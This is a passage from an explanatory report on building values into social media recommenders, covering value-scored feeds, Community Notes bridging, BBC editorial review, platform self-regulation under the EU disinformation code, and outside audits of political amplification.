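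Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that sharing power can conflict with profit. They expect participatory recommenders to start small, partly because a group small enough to manage can't represent a global population of users. A large platform seems unlikely to voluntarily let such a group veto a profitable feed.

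## Can chosen values be built into ranking?

Even when people agree on the values a feed should serve, engineers have to turn those values into numbers before software can rank posts by them. This used to be impractical for anything much subtler than a click, because nobody could label millions of posts by hand as caring or tolerant. Language models can now do the labelling, and several newer methods depend on them.

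### Scoring posts for human values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to re-rank an X feed by its user's values. The method uses 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He arranged them in a circle where neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, tend to go together, and values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

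A language model, GPT-4o, first rates each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (to see less of it) to 1 (to see more). Software then ranks the posts by the weighted sum of their ratings. Tied posts stay in the order X gave them.

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and wealth to −1, and leaves the other weights at 0.

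| Post | Caring | Achievement | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour organises meals for a sick family | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A colleague announces a promotion and thanks her team | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Somebody sneers at a charity for helping refugees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An investor shows off a new car | 0 | 3 | 6 | −4.5 |

The third post gets the same score as a bus timetable because the scale gives 0 both to posts that oppose a value and to posts unrelated to it. This user can therefore use the caring weight to raise kind posts, but not to push cruel posts below unrelated ones.

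The researchers tested whether people could recognise feeds ranked in this way. In the first study, 141 Americans answered 57 questions about their values and then compared two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, both drawn from about 270 posts in their own X feed. One kept X's ranking, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the participant held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time, but feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others only 47% of the time, no better than chance.

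In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised the feed that followed their settings 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Both studies took a single session and measured recognition, so they don't show whether anyone would want to use such a feed for a month.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation between X's ranking of posts and the users' own rankings (0.06, where 1 means the same order). They take this as a sign that X's ranking does not reflect the values people want to see, which seems too strong, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. Their better evidence is that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in X's feeds, while the values that increased most in the users' own feeds concerned other people's welfare.

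### People disagree about what a post expresses

In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated a total of 5,211 X posts on the same 19 values. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Its raters agreed that it expressed equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed widely about whether it expressed humility.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing how two raters ordered the 19 values for the same post. A correlation of 1 means the two orders were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

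| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

The measure is harsh because many posts express few values, so a small difference can reorder the whole list. Comparisons between rows are therefore more informative than the individual numbers. But the raters had all passed a short training course on what the values meant, so their disagreement wasn't simply due to not knowing the definitions.

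This complicates the re-ranking method. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against the average human rating and found that they were closer to it than a typical person's ratings. A model can do well on that test and still misjudge what a particular user sees in a post. A user who turns up humility gets posts that fit the model's idea of humility, which probably explains some of the failures to recognise feeds.

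Adjusting the model to each person helps, but it requires 25 extra questions. It suits users who are tuning their own feeds, but not a company that wants to promise everyone more tolerance, which would need one definition of tolerance for all its users. The people who label the training examples may also build their own outlook into the model's definition, since for eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped to predict whether they saw it in a post.

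### Approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking avoids having to define a value by relying on who approves of an item. It favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes adding context to posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate the notes. Until the end of February 2022, software counted a note as helpful if at least 84% of its raters did. Since then, it has worked from a prediction of each rating:

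rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software finds the positions that best explain past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right, so people who keep disagreeing end up far apart. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of the approval and the note's helpfulness stays low. In the version that researchers have studied, a note needed a helpfulness of 0.40.

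Here is a simplified case with 90 raters at position 1, ten at position −1, a baseline of 0.3 and no differences in leniency.

| | Approval among the 90 | Approval among the ten | Overall approval | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.2 |
| Note Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.4 |

The old rule would have accepted only P, and the new one accepts only Q.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the change. Contributors became less cleanly divided into two camps, and a score for this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of hostile interactions also rose, from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators rated the later notes higher, but they judged only 160 notes and the difference could be due to chance. The new rule may not have caused all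 of these changes, because the pool of contributors was also growing, but the pattern held among people who contributed in both periods.

Most notes never get the broad agreement they need to be displayed. According to research that Bertani and colleagues cite, only about 13% of posts that receive a note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. *Community Notes* (2025) adds that no notes appear on topics or in languages for which nobody volunteers, and reports the criticism that bridging neglects contentious claims that can be shown to be true or false. Even a correct note is not displayed if one side refuses to accept it.

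Community Notes selects notes, not posts for a feed. Axios reported in *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) that X began testing a similar approach to posts in June 2025 by asking contributors with different views to rate posts that were attracting likes. According to Social Media Today, X said these ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help highlight posts liked by people who normally disagree.

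The Prosocial Ranking Challenge put bridging into feeds, using predictions instead of votes. For one group, it replaced political posts with others that a language model judged both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Stray and colleagues found that this ranking had no statistically significant effect on polarisation. Promoting posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning had no significant effect by itself either. Polarisation fell significantly only when the ranking also demoted insults and outrage, though the difference between promoting alone and promoting with demotion could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore better for demoting hostile posts, which Piccardi and colleagues also tested, than for promoting bridging ones.

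Bridging also differs from showing people more posts from their political opponents. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) found in a computer simulation that boosting such posts had little effect on anything it measured, although simulated users are a weak guide to real ones.

### Diversity across a list

Diversity is a property of a whole list, so a team can't score it one article at a time. A common solution is to fill the list from the top and adjust the remaining scores after each choice. Suppose a news app has two articles in favour of a rent cap, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and one against it, with 0.6. The app shows the first, then takes 0.3 off the score of any article whose opinion is already in the list. The other article in favour drops to 0.5, so the one against takes second place. The order changes only if the deduction is more than 0.2. A newsroom could instead fill each place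 with the article that brings the list closest to one of the democratic targets that Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed.

A diverse list may not inform readers, because they can skip half of it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants did no better on questions about the news when stories from 95 reliable, politically varied outlets made up as much as 15% of their feeds.

Averages can also hide differences in what individuals see. If Welsh-language songs get a tenth of the plays on a music service, everyone may hear one occasionally, or one listener in ten may hear nothing else. Researchers who study public broadcasting have proposed measuring "commonality", which distinguishes these cases by checking whether the whole audience encounters a type of work. Editors have to choose which types to measure. Even when the score is high, people don't feel they are sharing an experience, because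 the app presents each song as a personal pick.

### Asking in plain language

With sliders, users can only choose from values that somebody else has listed. Longer lists help a little, and *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues with 78 of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type a request instead, such as a film with a particular mood or no war films at all. The request adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

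score = usual score + w × match with the request

The match is an estimate of how satisfied this user would be with the item, given the request. A language model could make the estimate directly, but it would have to reconsider every item for each new request, which is infeasible with a catalogue of billions. The researchers therefore had one language model invent requests and another judge how well various films met them. They used 220,000 of these examples to train a faster system, which compares lists of numbers representing requests and films, much as X's candidate search does for users and posts.

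The system can prepare the films' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one new list. This takes little enough computation that the system can influence which items become candidates. The value sliders, by contrast, could only reorder posts that X had already picked, so a user who wanted posts about achievement got none if X had picked none.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films, spent eight minutes looking for something to watch with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters and a text box. On seven-point scales, they rated their sense of control at an average of 5.4 with the text box and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 with it and 4.9 without. They had already seen 5% of the films recommended with the text box, compared with 15% of those recommended without it.

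Participants marked 16% of the films as interesting with the text box and 14% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues say the method did not reduce engagement, but a study of 19 film enthusiasts could easily miss a moderate fall. Choosing a film is also a favourable test, because people often know what they are in the mood for, while someone opening a social media feed may have no request to make.

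### Feeds that users choose or build

On Bluesky, a social network with more than 42 million users, anyone can build a feed that others can use. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) calls these custom feeds the first widely used case of recommendation by third-party "middleware", software that sits between a platform and its users. Bluesky's own web app has no tool for making them, so creators use outside tools or write their own code. Bluesky has over 50,000 custom feeds, according to Adam Connell's *Bluesky Statistics For 2026*.

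One of them, called For You, finds people who like the same posts as the user and recommends what else they like. Willison (2026) reports that it serves about 72,000 people from a gaming PC in its creator's living room. This is roughly one in 580 Bluesky accounts. The share of active users must be higher because many accounts are dormant, and BusinessGhana's *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap* reports that daily use fell 40% in the year to October 2025. Many other people will be using different custom feeds. Since one home PC can serve this many people, computing power is probably not what prevents small groups from offering rival recommenders on other platforms. Most large platforms, unlike Bluesky, don't give outsiders access to posts and likes.

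Custom feeds can also serve much narrower purposes. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of posts about academic research and finds that people interacted with more such posts after adopting it.

Large platforms have begun to offer their own controls. The National (2026) reports that users of Meta's network Threads had been jokingly addressing posts to its algorithm, and that in December 2025 Zuckerberg announced a test of a feature that would act on such posts. These "Dear Algo" requests were public and expired after three days, according to PPC Land. Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* reports that Threads added "Your Algo" in June 2026. AI Directory says this lets users make requests privately and have them last for one, three or seven days. It also describes sliders on TikTok that adjust how much users see of various topics.

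Instagram shows users a list of topics it thinks they like and lets them edit it. It started with short videos in October 2025 and later added the main feed. A Social Media Today writer predicted that people wouldn't use the list. Meta's *User Control* (2026) describes the company's many settings, but public figures for how many people use them are hard to find. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use older controls, such as "see less often" buttons, and that these controls often don't work.

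Most of the new controls concern topics, which makes them easy to understand. A user can ask for more basketball, but it is much less clear how to ask for posts they won't regret reading.

### Public-service values at the BBC

The BBC has less reason than most companies to maximise clicks. A licence fee pays for most of its work in Britain, and its Royal Charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive output. By 2023, the team that builds its recommenders had developed a process in which data scientists, product managers and editors apply these purposes.

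Data scientists first compared models on two measurable qualities, accuracy (how well each model predicted people's past choices) and coverage (how much of the catalogue it recommended). In one personalised recommender, they also corrected for popularity. Items that the BBC shows often get more clicks simply because more people see them, so the correction gives extra weight to clicks on rarely shown items.

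The team could learn little about impartiality or harm from these numbers, so it relied on editors. Editors picked material likely to cause trouble, such as political, legally sensitive or distressing stories, and data scientists ran it through a prototype. The editors then rated the recommendations in an internal web tool and explained what was wrong. The data scientists adjusted the model or wrote rules to remove or demote certain items. They also added automated tests to check that the rules kept working. A recommender reached the public only after it had stayed above a quality threshold for several weeks in a row.

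BBC staff had already edited or commissioned everything in the catalogue, so many of the risks came from combinations of items. A comedy sketch and a report of a fatal crash may each be fine alone but inappropriate when software recommends one beneath the other. Editors can look for such cases in a catalogue they know, but the method would be much harder to apply to a site where users upload millions of videos.

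The team never found a metric for public-service value as a whole. The BBC's values could stop a recommender from launching, but after launch the team still judged it mainly by the proportion of recommendations that people clicked, a measure its own staff called naive.

Other difficulties were organisational. Editors wanted audiences to share some experiences, while product managers wanted each person to find something relevant. One possible compromise was to offer a row chosen by editors alongside a personalised one. Data scientists and editors also lacked a common vocabulary. A rule that blocked an item could also remove it from places where it would have been appropriate. The team had no good way to meet the duty to serve everyone, which rules out the usual commercial strategy of concentrating on the people who are easiest to please.

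### Gaming, cost and defaults

The BBC could ask its editors about what it couldn't measure, but an automated ranker can only reward the signs of a value, and authors can learn to imitate those signs. If a model promotes posts that sound curious and compassionate, somebody with a grievance can have another model rewrite an attack in that style. The browser-extension experiments could not detect such imitation because they left authors' incentives unchanged.

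Bridging is probably harder to game, since an item needs approval from people who usually disagree. But incentives can still skew the ratings. New contributors to Community Notes must show that their ratings tend to match the eventual verdict before they can write notes. Bertani and colleagues suggest that rating notes "not helpful" is an easier way to qualify, because a rater can justify it by finding one flaw, while an honest "helpful" requires checking the sources. This might explain some of the extra negativity after 2022. In principle, a group could also rate as its opponents do on notes it doesn't care about, so that its approval of the notes it does care about looks like agreement between opposing sides.

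The effect on engagement depends on the platform and the method. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking based on predicted approval from both parties reduced time on X, while the other four appeared to increase it. On Facebook, time spent fell by an average of 22 seconds a day, which would be 1.2% for a user who spends half an hour a day there. If advertising revenue fell in proportion, a company earning $100 billion a year from ads would lose $1.2 billion, which would be hard to defend when deciding whether to launch the change.

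A platform can largely avoid this drawback by making the new ranking optional, but then few people will get it. If 2% of users change their settings, the other 98% still get the company's default, and the 2% are probably the people who already think hardest about what they read. On Threads, even people who ask for a change get the default back within a week unless they ask again. Building the values into the default would reach everyone, but then somebody would have to choose them for everyone.

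## How far do platforms' own rules and promises restrain them?

A company that builds values into its default feed can also publicly promise to keep them there. Such promises are a form of self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules, or agree on rules with others, without a law requiring it.

| Form | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation guidelines | The company | The company | Bad publicity, if anyone notices |
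| Transparency reports | The company, by choosing what to count | Usually the company | Bad publicity |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's rules, read with human rights standards | The board | Meta must restore or remove the post |
| Industry codes | The companies that sign, often under pressure from governments or advertisers | Mostly the signatories, in their own reports | Bad publicity, sometimes lost advertising |
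| Safety ratings | The rating body | Outside experts | A poor rating |
| Internal integrity teams | Executives | The team | Whatever executives decide |

### Posts that stay up but aren't recommended

The recommendation guidelines that Facebook and Instagram issued in 2020 cover clickbait, miracle cures and posts that fact-checkers have rated false, among other things. Facebook added a list of what it moves down in the feed in 2021. Mozilla's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* welcomes that list as a step forward but finds its categories vague. It also points out that platforms count removals in their transparency reports and leave out demotions, and that they usually tell users about a removal but demote posts silently. (Since 2022 Instagram has let professional accounts check whether it can recommend their posts.)

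Platforms' own rules can have large effects. YouTube reported in 2019 that its changes had cut the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos by 70%, though only YouTube knew which videos it had counted.

Outsiders managed to check one promise. In October 2020 Zuckerberg told a Senate hearing that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup, a news organisation, was paying a panel of users to share what Facebook showed them. It found that 12 of the 100 groups most often recommended to the panel in December were political. Facebook blamed technical problems, which may well be true, but it had not itself announced the failure.

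### What transparency reports count

In its reports, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. For the third quarter of 2021, it estimated that bullying made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram. In an internal survey that year, 28% of users said they had seen bullying there in the past week. Dozens of American states compared the two figures in a lawsuit they brought in 2023.

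Both figures could be right. If 0.055% of views are of bullying and somebody sees 600 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one bullying post is 1 − (1 − 0.00055)^600, or about 28%. Users may also count posts that don't break Meta's rules. Meta regularly published the share of views, which seems negligible. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, wrote to Zuckerberg about the gap between the two figures in October 2021 and took the matter to the Senate two years later.

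Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) still includes measures of prevalence and the precision of enforcement. Neither shows how ranking affects posts that break no rule, which are nearly all posts.

### The Oversight Board's reach

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, and the board has heard cases since 2020. Its decisions bind Meta on whether a post stays up, comes down or gets a warning screen, but not on how posts are ranked. A user can't appeal to the board because a post appeared fortieth instead of fourth, and the board can't order Meta to change a ranking weight. It can recommend changes to ranking, which Meta must answer publicly but can reject.

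The board also depends on Meta for information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven, including one about how its feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. Facebook also told the board that cross-check, a system of extra review for prominent accounts, affected only a small number of decisions. Documents from Frances Haugen then revealed that cross-check covered 5.8 million users in 2020, and the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

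### Codes, ratings and integrity teams

Advertisers can use their spending to support an industry code. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which the World Federation of Advertisers founded in 2019, defined kinds of content that adverts should not appear beside. X sued in August 2024, alleging an illegal boycott, and the federation closed the alliance within days, saying the case had drained its resources.

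Platforms have more recently turned to ratings. In October 2025 Meta announced that teenagers' Instagram accounts would by default follow standards based on the PG-13 film rating. The Motion Picture Association, which runs the film ratings, told Meta to stop using the label because the association had played no part in Meta's system. In February 2026 Meta, TikTok and Snap agreed to let outside experts rate how well they protect teenagers' mental health. The Mental Health Coalition, a non-profit group, leads the scheme, under which a poor rating would embarrass a company but not lead to a fine.

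Integrity teams look for harm and propose fixes. They have better information than anyone else, but they work for the executives whose products they criticise. In 2021, Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics published a study showing that the platform's ranking amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Musk dismissed most of the team a year later. Facebook broke up its civic integrity team shortly after the 2020 election, saying it was spreading the team's work across other departments. Haugen has said she lost faith in the company when it broke up the team.

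Haugen's documents also included a 2019 slide in which such researchers reported that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The figure also relied on the girls' own accounts, which can't establish that Instagram was the cause. But in August 2021, when two senators asked whether its research had ever found harm to young people's mental health, Facebook replied that experts did not agree on how much screen time was too much, and did not mention the slide. The documents are therefore better evidence that Facebook withheld what it knew than that Instagram caused the harm.

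Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a similar case. In a Meta experiment, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the study's method was flawed. The public learns about systemic problems at platforms largely from people who report them, and the Forum on Information and Democracy recommends that platforms not fire or otherwise punish those people.

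### Meta's retreat from politics, and its return

Facebook began reducing political content in 2021. "People have told us they want to see less political content," Meta said in a statement quoted by NPR (2024). However, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that when Facebook tried a drastic reduction, reputable publishers lost more views than less trusted ones, complaints about misinformation rose and users disliked the result. Facebook adopted a milder version instead.

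In February 2024 Meta extended the policy to Instagram and Threads, which stopped recommending political posts from accounts users didn't follow unless they opted in. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, had long maintained, seemingly on principle, that it was "not our place" to show people such posts.

Threads and Instagram's policy of not recommending political posts lasted eleven months. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Mosseri announced that both apps would start recommending them again. The Washington Times (2025) reports his two reasons, that many people wanted this content and that it had proved "impractical to draw a red line" around politics. According to Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*, users could now choose to see less political content, a standard amount or more, with standard as the default.

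The second reason is not very convincing, because Meta still has to decide which posts are political in order to offer the "less" setting. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, describes political posts as those potentially related to laws, elections or social topics. A rough definition might be good enough for an optional setting but not for everyone's default, though Mosseri did not make that argument.

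The first reason is hard to check. Meta cited users' wishes both when it reduced political content and when it brought it back, and published little that would let outsiders test either claim. Business Today (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that linked the reversal to a friendlier approach to the Trump administration. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* recounts that the same set of changes included replacing fact-checkers with a version of Community Notes and relaxing rules on criticism of immigrants and transgender people. The timing makes a political motive plausible, but users' wishes could also have changed.

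Nobody outside Meta had to approve either its limits on political content or its decision to reverse them. The reversal wasn't necessarily bad, and anyone who agreed with an article in The Conversation that the limits were terrible for democracy should have welcomed it. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights, but the board could only recommend that Meta carry one out.

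### The EU's disinformation code

In 2018 several platforms signed the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation, which was voluntary. The European Commission warned early on that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory, as EUbusiness (2019) reported. A stronger version with 128 measures followed in June 2022, though the Commission stressed that it did not endorse the Code. Signatories could choose which measures to accept and could leave just by notifying their task-force. Musk withdrew Twitter in May 2023, according to the Daily Tribune (2025).

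On 1 July 2025 the Code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Joining is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check every year whether very large platforms keep the promises they signed. Full adherence may also count towards their legal duty to reduce systemic risks.

Companies revised their lists of promises in January 2025, before the audits could begin. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* reports that companies agreed to 31% fewer measures than in 2022, and 64% fewer in support of fact-checking. In a letter quoted by Brussels Signal (2025), Google had said it would leave every fact-checking commitment in the code "before it becomes a DSA Code of Conduct". It also refused to use fact-checks in ranking.

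Not all of the reduction was a retreat. Measures on political advertising account for about a fifth of it, and Google and TikTok said these no longer applied because they did not accept political adverts. (Democracy Reporting International replies that a ban also needs enforcing, and that companies should report how they do it.)

The form TikTok (2025) submitted and the late-2025 report in Google's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* show what happened to the promises about recommenders.

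| What the measure asks | Google Search and YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Curb viral disinformation, for example by ranking it lower and authoritative sources higher (18.1) | Dropped | Dropped |
| Publish and enforce policies to limit harmful falsehoods (18.2) | Kept | Kept |
| Explain the recommender's main parameters (19.1) | Kept | Kept |
| Let users change their recommender options (19.2) | Kept | Kept |
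| Use signals of news sources' trustworthiness in recommendations, or let users choose to (22.2) | Not signed | Not signed |

Both companies still promise to describe their ranking, but neither promises under the Code to design it against disinformation. Measure 18.1 also called for estimates of how well that design worked, such as how far views of disinformation had fallen. TikTok's explanation was that the DSA already covers the matter and that auditors check its compliance. This is a reasonable point, but the DSA's duty to reduce risks is much more general, and a company that signed 18.1 would have had to try to estimate the effect of its design.

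LinkedIn also dropped its promise of safe design and all its fact-checking measures. It said the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, but Democracy Reporting International found that LinkedIn's own risk assessment rated election misinformation as a high risk.

Compliance was patchy even before the cuts. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, and rated four companies on three fact-checking commitments. Of the twelve ratings, seven were for partial compliance, five for low and none for full. When fact-checkers rated a post false, they didn't know how far the platform lowered its ranking. They thought fairly well of Meta's programme and poorly of TikTok's, though only four of the 50 agreements they assessed were with TikTok.

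The first reports since the conversion appeared in March 2026. Google (2026) repeats many answers about Search from its previous report, with a note that there is nothing new to share, and calls several measures of exposure "not feasible". Meta leaves blank the number of views that networks of fake accounts received before it removed them.

Companies have behaved differently over a related code on illegal hate speech. Agence Europe notes that they sought to bring that code under the DSA, and the European Commission still lists X among its signatories. This is probably because European law already requires platforms to deal with illegal content once they know about it, so the code adds little to their obligations. That requirement doesn't cover most disinformation, which is legal.

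### When voluntary measures last

Self-regulation is fast. Facebook made its 63 emergency changes around the 2020 election far more quickly than any parliament could have passed a law. Self-regulation also draws on knowledge that outsiders lack, since only Facebook's staff could have discovered how the anger reaction was affecting the feed. And it keeps governments from deciding what platforms show, which matters because a government that can order a platform to show less politics might start by reducing criticism of itself.

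Voluntary commitments can be close to legal obligations. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) calls the EU's codes "allegedly voluntary". The criticism has some merit, because the Commission chairs the disinformation code's task-force, and a platform's refusal to take part without a good explanation may count against it under the DSA. But X left the code anyway and Google dropped fact-checking, so companies could resist the pressure.

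The main objection is that a company can abandon a promise as quickly as it made it. Companies are most tempted to do so when the promise reduces revenue, as Zuckerberg's reluctance to extend the change to reshares suggests, or when an owner's politics or the government changes. Publishing more reports doesn't solve this. The Forum on Information and Democracy warns that platforms can satisfy transparency rules by reporting regularly without changing anything.

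Some voluntary measures have lasted, and they tend to cost platforms little. WhatsApp has limited message forwarding since 2018, and the limit loses it hardly any revenue. WhatsApp and Messenger each dropped only three of their measures under the disinformation code in 2025, while TikTok dropped 42. Measures are also more likely to last if users can see them. Meta changed its default for political content but kept a setting for people who want less of it, and those people would notice if the setting disappeared.

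Companies also find a promise easier to keep when their competitors are bound by it. TikTok said so in its form, accepting several fact-checking measures only if similar services did the same. Google dropped all of its fact-checking measures in the same month.

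## How can outsiders find out what a recommender does?

To check a company's promise about ranking, outsiders have to know what its software showed people and why. This has become harder. X ended free research access to its data in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, as Boutopoulou recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). Outsiders now rely on six kinds of evidence, all with large gaps.

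| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How a feed responds to behaviour that the researcher controls | What real people see |
| Data donated by users | What particular people watched | People who don't donate, and posts the software passed over |
| Browser extensions | What appeared on a screen, and what happens when it changes | Most phone use |
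| Released source code | Which signals and rules a system can use | What those rules do to actual posts |
| Data access under the DSA | Potentially, what the company's own records show | Anything the researcher didn't know to ask for |
| Paid audits | Whether a company meets its legal duties | Effects that no legal duty covers |

### Amplified compared with what?

Many auditors try to measure amplification by dividing the share of views that one kind of post gets in the ranked feed by its share in some baseline. Their choice of baseline can determine whether they find amplification.

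Suppose posts supporting one party make up 10% of what followed accounts publish but get 15% of views in a time-ordered feed and 18% in the ranked feed.

| Baseline | Share in the baseline | Share in the ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What followed accounts publish | 10% | 18% | 1.8 times |
| Views in a time-ordered feed | 15% | 18% | 1.2 times |

Both figures are correct. Even without ranking, these posts get 1.5 times their proportional share of attention, perhaps because the party's supporters post when most people open the app, or because the heaviest users follow more of them. Ranking multiplies that by 1.2, for a total of 1.8. The 1.2 figure shows what would change if the platform switched ranking off, while 1.8 shows how the attention the posts get compares with their proportional share. If their share in the time-ordered feed had been 20%, the same ranked feed would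 still have amplified them 1.8 times relative to their proportional share, but slightly suppressed them (0.9 times) relative to the time-ordered feed.

The figure of 1.2 may also be too low, because people choose whom to follow partly from what ranking has shown them. Gauthier and colleagues found that X users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) treats follow networks and the recommender as separate sources of skew in the 2022 US midterms, but over several years each influences the other.

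Twitter itself had a much better baseline for its 2021 study of politicians' reach, one that outsiders can't create. It had kept a random 1% of its users, nearly two million accounts, on a time-ordered feed for years.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara point out in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) that posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have no time-ordered baseline. These posts made up about half of X's ranked feed in 2024. In the example, suppose the party's posts are 14% of the half that comes from followed accounts and 22% of the other half, which averages 18%. Among followed accounts, ranking has slightly reduced the party's share, from 15% to 14%. The whole increase comes from accounts that users don't follow, and it isn't obvious how often those accounts' posts should have appeared.

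### Test accounts and elections

Ye and colleagues built their own baseline by creating 120 accounts on X before the 2024 US election. Thirty followed left-leaning media and leading Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning media and leading Republicans, 30 followed a balanced mix, and 30 followed nobody. The accounts never liked or clicked on anything. From 2 October to 19 November, software recorded each account's ranked feed four times a day and collected 9.79 million posts.

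The researchers counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top. They then compared the partisan feeds with the balanced ones:

amplification = (exposure in partisan feeds + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

An author with an exposure of 4 in left-leaning feeds and 1 in balanced feeds scores (4 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) − 1, or 150%. An author with 0.4 and 0.1 scores only 27%, although the ratio is also four to one. Adding 1 keeps authors who rarely appear from getting very large percentages by chance, but it also means these percentages can't be compared with the 1.2 and 1.8 above. The position weights are less well founded. The researchers derived them from how views are spread over an account's videos on sites such as TikTok and YouTube, not from how far people scroll on X.

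Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more of their own side, and less of the other, than balanced accounts did. The accounts that followed nobody saw more right-leaning material, even though they had expressed no political preference. This doesn't establish that X favoured the right on purpose, though many people will suspect it because Musk had endorsed Trump that July. The feeds would look the same if right-leaning posts were more numerous or attracted more replies.

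TikTok's feed depends mostly on what the user watches, so a test account can't just follow people. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their accounts first. Each week from the end of April 2024, they created 21 accounts with locations set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account spent a day watching up to 400 videos favouring one party, except for a few neutral accounts that skipped this step. For the next six days, the accounts watched whatever TikTok recommended, with an hour's break after every ten videos to avoid looking like bots. Three language models then classified the videos by majority vote.

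Republican-trained accounts got about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing party. The gap appeared in all three states, and videos attacking the other party accounted for most of it.

The study also shows how test accounts can fail. Only 323 of 567 runs were usable, because TikTok detected some of the bots and others lost their internet connection. Stronger bot detection after 11 November ended the data collection early. The models classified videos by their transcripts, but only 23% of the distinct videos had one. The researchers did find a similar partisan mix in a sample of videos without transcripts.

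Republican channels had more likes and followers than Democratic ones, which might explain the gap, but the gap persisted when Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. This result is inconclusive because outsiders can't see how long people watched each video, which is one of the signals TikTok uses, and because the public counts are partly a result of earlier recommendations.

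TikTok usually objects that bots don't behave like real users. When the *Wall Street Journal* ran a similar test in 2021, the company replied that real users have diverse interests. The objection is good against claims about what a typical user sees, since hardly anyone watches 400 partisan videos in a day. It is weaker against a comparison between two sets of bots that behave the same way, because they are equally unlike real users.

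A test before Germany's February 2025 election shows the problem with a weak baseline. The campaign group Global Witness set up three accounts on each of three platforms and looked at the party-political posts recommended from accounts that the test accounts didn't follow. On TikTok, 78% of these posts supported the far-right AfD, and on X 64% did. The AfD won about 21% of the vote, but vote share is a poor baseline for a feed because the party and its supporters were unusually active online. The feeds were certainly lopsided, but it is unclear how much of that was due to ranking, and nine accounts is a very small sample.

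### Data from real users

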